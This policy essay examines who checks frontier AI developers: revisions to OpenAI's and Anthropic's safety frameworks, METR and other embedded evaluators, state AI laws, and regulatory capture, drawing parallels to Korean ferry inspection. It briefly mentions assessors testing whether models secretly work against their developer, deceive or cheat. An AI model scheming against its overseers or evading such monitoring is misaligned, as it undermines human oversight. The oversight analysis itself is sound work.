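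A pause also loses more progress as AI does more of the research. If AI doubles a lab's speed, a two-week pause loses as much progress as a four-week pause would have before. The September pause covered running the most capable models with tools, so researchers may also have lost some of the AI help they relied on.

Rivals can continue working during a pause. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports OpenAI's view that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI therefore proposed that all developers follow the same rules and show that their safeguards work before their AI passes certain levels of ability. But companies that agree to slow down together may face challenges under competition law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported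 a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for slower development, and TechSpot reports that his support helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

OpenAI's releases suggest that the delay from pausing was bearable. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, a third of the 75 days between the safety reports for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. The GPT-6.2 report appeared 47 days after the second pause ended. OpenAI might have released the model sooner without pausing, but it remained competitive. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, and no leading lab is known to have tried one.

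Axios reported in November 2026 that many staff at AI labs think unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Their fear alone doesn't show that anyone is rushing, and a careful company should keep such models from the public. But a lab that decides against releasing a model can still train it, test it and, if it passes internal review, let staff use it with access to the company's source code.

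## Who checks frontier AI developers

After the Sewol sank, Korean investigators established who had inspected the ferry, who paid the inspectors, who could have stopped it and who had seen its cargo figures. For a frontier model in the United States, the answer to all four questions has mostly been the developer. Since 2023 the leading companies have set written limits for themselves, and in 2026 they began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Several states have also passed laws. Any of these measures could give power to someone who does not answer to the person setting the launch date.

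### Limits that companies write for themselves

A safety framework sets thresholds for a model's dangerous abilities. Once a model crosses one, the company must have the matching safeguards in place before it continues. Companies are meant to set these rules early, while nobody has a launch at stake. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, an idea taken from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

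Such a limit is less firm than a ship's. Engineers can calculate how much cargo a hull can carry, but people have to judge whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The company can also rewrite its limit, while Cheonghaejin could not change the 987-tonne limit it ignored.

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

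The clause rests on a reasonable argument that one company's restraint prevents little harm if the same ability is already on sale elsewhere. The objection is that it ties the limit to the least careful competitor, so if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules everywhere. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, noticed another change that the company had left off its list of revisions. The framework no longer generally required tests of fine-tuned models, which OpenAI had promised but mostly not run, so the change brought the rule into line with the company's practice.

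In May 2025, Anthropic weakened the security requirement for its third safety level, about a week before it first applied that level to a model. The requirement had been to protect the model's files from thieves, including the company's own employees. The revision excluded sophisticated insiders, a group that included staff who already had lasting access to the systems handling those files. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that this could leave out many of the people best placed to steal them. In Anthropic's defence, a determined insider is much harder to stop than an outsider, and a standard that nobody can meet is not much use, but the company knew this when it wrote the original requirement.

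The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors continued. The company also argued that the science of testing was too uncertain for sharp thresholds, and that no single company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help. It replaced the promise with a published safety plan and regular risk reports, some with outside review. Chris Painter, now METR's president, told Time he worried that without sharp thresholds the danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm.

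| Revision | Effect on the rule | How near the limit was |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed looser safeguards if a rival released a risky model | OpenAI had said two months earlier that its models were close to helping novices with known biological threats |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Narrowed the group of thieves the company had to guard against | About a week away |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed the promise to pause alone | Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating research |

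All three revisions relaxed a rule as a limit came near, much as South Korea raised the age limit for ferries as its fleet grew old. But relaxing the rules did not always make the companies less cautious. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology in July 2025 and added safeguards, and in August 2026 it slowed work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. Anthropic applied the narrowed standard to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model needed it.

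The critic Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never adopt strict ones. But in *Anthropic Risk Report*, he argues that the bar should be much higher when a release is pending, since people in a hurry will find reasons why a threshold should not count. He wants companies to keep to a threshold even when they have come to think it is mistaken, and accept the consequences. That seems right for changes made days before a launch. It is harder to apply to Anthropic's February 2026 change, because Anthropic objected to pausing alone at any time, and seven months later its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down together.

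### METR at Anthropic

Outsiders can't easily check a company's claim about whether it has reached a limit. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

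Outsiders know about the difference because METR read both versions. One of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

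In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and Anthropic agreed to revise the public version. Outside review has changed what the company tells the public, but there is no published case of it changing whether Anthropic trained or released a model.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR wrote that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because it was an informal trial done under confidentiality agreements. By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

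Anthropic went further in October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

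Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. These include customers' data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

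METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and list what was missing, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

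For this project, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, which is broader than the redaction categories it announced in October. The work began in August, before the announcement, so the newer terms may prove better, but that won't be clear until a report has been written entirely under them.

The project was also small. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. That check would have been the most useful for judging schedule pressure, because a company in a hurry may move computing power from safety work to the next model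 long before it skips a test.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI says it has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations and their tasks.

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
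|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably a new test of its monitoring | METR sets priorities within the agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December |
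| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

These tasks cover training and internal use, where the 2026 incidents happened. This improves on testing only shortly before a release. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused.

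The most important restriction in Transluce's agreement is that its team can examine at least one model OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish any results about it. The public will therefore learn only about models already on sale, while the incidents of 2026 mostly involved models that were not. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board will receive the complete report, and OpenAI said in 2024 that this committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with a safety concern. An assessor who found something alarming could therefore take it to people with the power to act, though they would decide whether to do so.

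Critics focused on the assessors' access to OpenAI's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

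*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects the company from rumours, but it would also have applied to the engineers' objections on the eve of the Challenger launch. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

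Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices and that OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them voluntarily. He also thinks the programme does not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair, judging by the published terms.

### Comparing the evaluators with the ferry inspectors

| | Korean ferry safety managers before 2014 | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
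| Who chooses them | The shipowners' association | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The ferry companies | Donors; Anthropic supplies free use of its models | At Transluce, donors and other backers; OpenAI covers computing |
| What they see | A load line and a form | Much of what the company's risk staff see | What OpenAI agrees to for each task |
| Who edits the findings | Their employer could reprimand them | METR, subject to redactions | The assessor, subject to redactions |
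| Power to stop work | Could only ask the coastguard | None | None; Transluce can appeal to a board committee |

The evaluators are better placed than the ferry safety managers were in most respects. They have expert knowledge, see far more, and publish under their own names. A safety manager who found an overloaded ferry reported to an association that sold insurance to the ferry's owner.

AI evaluators have less power to stop work than South Korea's ferry safety managers had. By 2014 a safety manager could no longer forbid a ship to sail, but he could ask the coastguard to do so. In the United States, an evaluator who wants a release or a training run stopped can ask only the company. The company can also end its arrangement with the evaluator, whereas the ferry managers' role was set by law and a shipowner could not cancel it by himself.

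METR's independence is also in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It also discloses that its staff have friends at the labs. Gyges traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic and whose former head now works there, and argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to withdraw. Gyges also points out that METR had only about 35 employees, while Anthropic had thousands.

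Some of this is less damaging than it sounds, because METR has acted in ways a captured inspector probably would not. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not depend on any one company to survive. It has since publicly criticised Anthropic's redactions and found that the company's models had plausibly crossed a threshold. When a member of the team at Anthropic turned out to have declined a job offer from the company, METR disclosed this and had a colleague review the person's work.

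The argument about access is stronger. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. Knowing this, METR might avoid some questions without ever being reprimanded, and even METR would find that hard to detect. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a wider gap in trust, because evaluators and the industry draw on the same pool of funders. It also describes the opposing commercial pressure, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to sell shares to the public at valuations of trillions of dollars.

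Shipping shows one way to handle the problem of who pays for inspection. In *The Legacies of State Corporatism in Korea*, You and Park describe how classification societies elsewhere became competent inspectors because insurers wanted proof that ships were sound, and shipowners accepted strict inspection to get lower premiums. A lax inspection saves the shipowner money but costs the insurer. AI has no comparable insurance market yet, and insurers have no long record of losses from which to price the risk.

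Evaluators need more than access and money. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that they also need the right expertise and consistent methods, because nobody can compare results that different teams obtain in different ways. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on what companies decide to build.

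### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which would have been the relevant subject in the summer of 2026. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

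Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own safety framework now faces a fine, not just embarrassment. The company still writes the framework, but if it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would not have prevented any of the three revisions, but it makes quiet revisions harder. Companies may also be tempted to promise less, since they can be fined for breaking their promises.

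New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to a million dollars for a first violation. For a company just large enough to fall under the act, the maximum fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The Korean law of October 2026 allows fines of up to 5 per cent of operating profit, which would deter a profitable company far more.

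Unlike the other two, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as a first for an American state. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with their accountants, the state will have delegated inspection much as Korea did for smaller bridges, whose managers hired the engineers who assessed their safety.

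The federal government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the newsletter Transformer ran an issue headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Congress was considering stronger government powers in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a survey by the same newsletter, covers three proposals that would each let the government block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest at launch, creating a true hold point by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which could no longer choose their inspectors or dismiss them. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. None of the three had become law.

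All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. Japan had a similar arrangement, with its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Research cited by You and Park blamed this conflict of interest, along with the movement of officials into the industry, for the weak regulation before the 2011 Fukushima accident.

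No American official can currently refuse permission for a release. A state can fine a developer afterwards, and a court might order it to stop. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission is due to gain the power in August 2026 to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market, but developers do not need the Commission's approval to launch. Only the company's leaders and, at OpenAI, a committee of the board can reliably block a release.

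### Whether this is capture

You and Park borrow a test for regulatory capture from Daniel Carpenter, who also led the study of drug deadlines. To count as capture, policy must have moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, partly because of the industry's own efforts. A lobbying budget alone does not meet the test, since every large industry has one.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the highest fine to $3 million and brought the text close to California's law. The changes were in the direction the industry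 wanted, but lobbying may not have been the only reason for them. Days before Hochul signed, President Trump had ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws, which also gave New York reason for caution.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk and required yearly audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, enacted a year later, included neither the ban nor the audits. Legislators in both states had voted for something like a hold point, but the laws that took effect did not include one.

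Election spending has grown since then. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than 100 million dollars in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, as a state legislator. Such spending is a warning to other legislators, whether or not it changes the result. But Anthropic gave 20 million dollars in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation. The leading AI companies are therefore funding opposite sides of the argument, unlike the Korean ferry owners, who were represented by a single association.

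People also move between the labs and government. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI safety institute, went on to work for Anthropic, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) hired its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, from OpenAI. Moves into government bring in expertise that the state cannot easily find elsewhere, and AISI has since published unflattering results about OpenAI's models. Moves out of government raise the same concern as Korea's parachute appointments, that officials may go easy on a future employer. No published evidence shows that any of these people did so, and requiring a gap between the two jobs would reduce the risk without keeping experts out.

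The strongest evidence that the industry has not captured lawmakers is that the rules have tightened. Much of the industry had wanted a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Three states then passed AI laws, and by December 2026 Congress had bills before it that would have seemed extreme two years earlier. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the industry can weaken particular bills.

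"Capture" is also an odd word for a field with so few regulators, a point Gyges makes about METR, which has never been one. The closer Korean parallel is from 1996, when coastal ferry companies persuaded the government to drop an international safety code on the grounds that they already had safety managers. AI companies could likewise cite embedded evaluators as a reason for Congress to wait. So far they have mostly done the opposite. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence. Transluce wrote when it announced its pilot that such assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.
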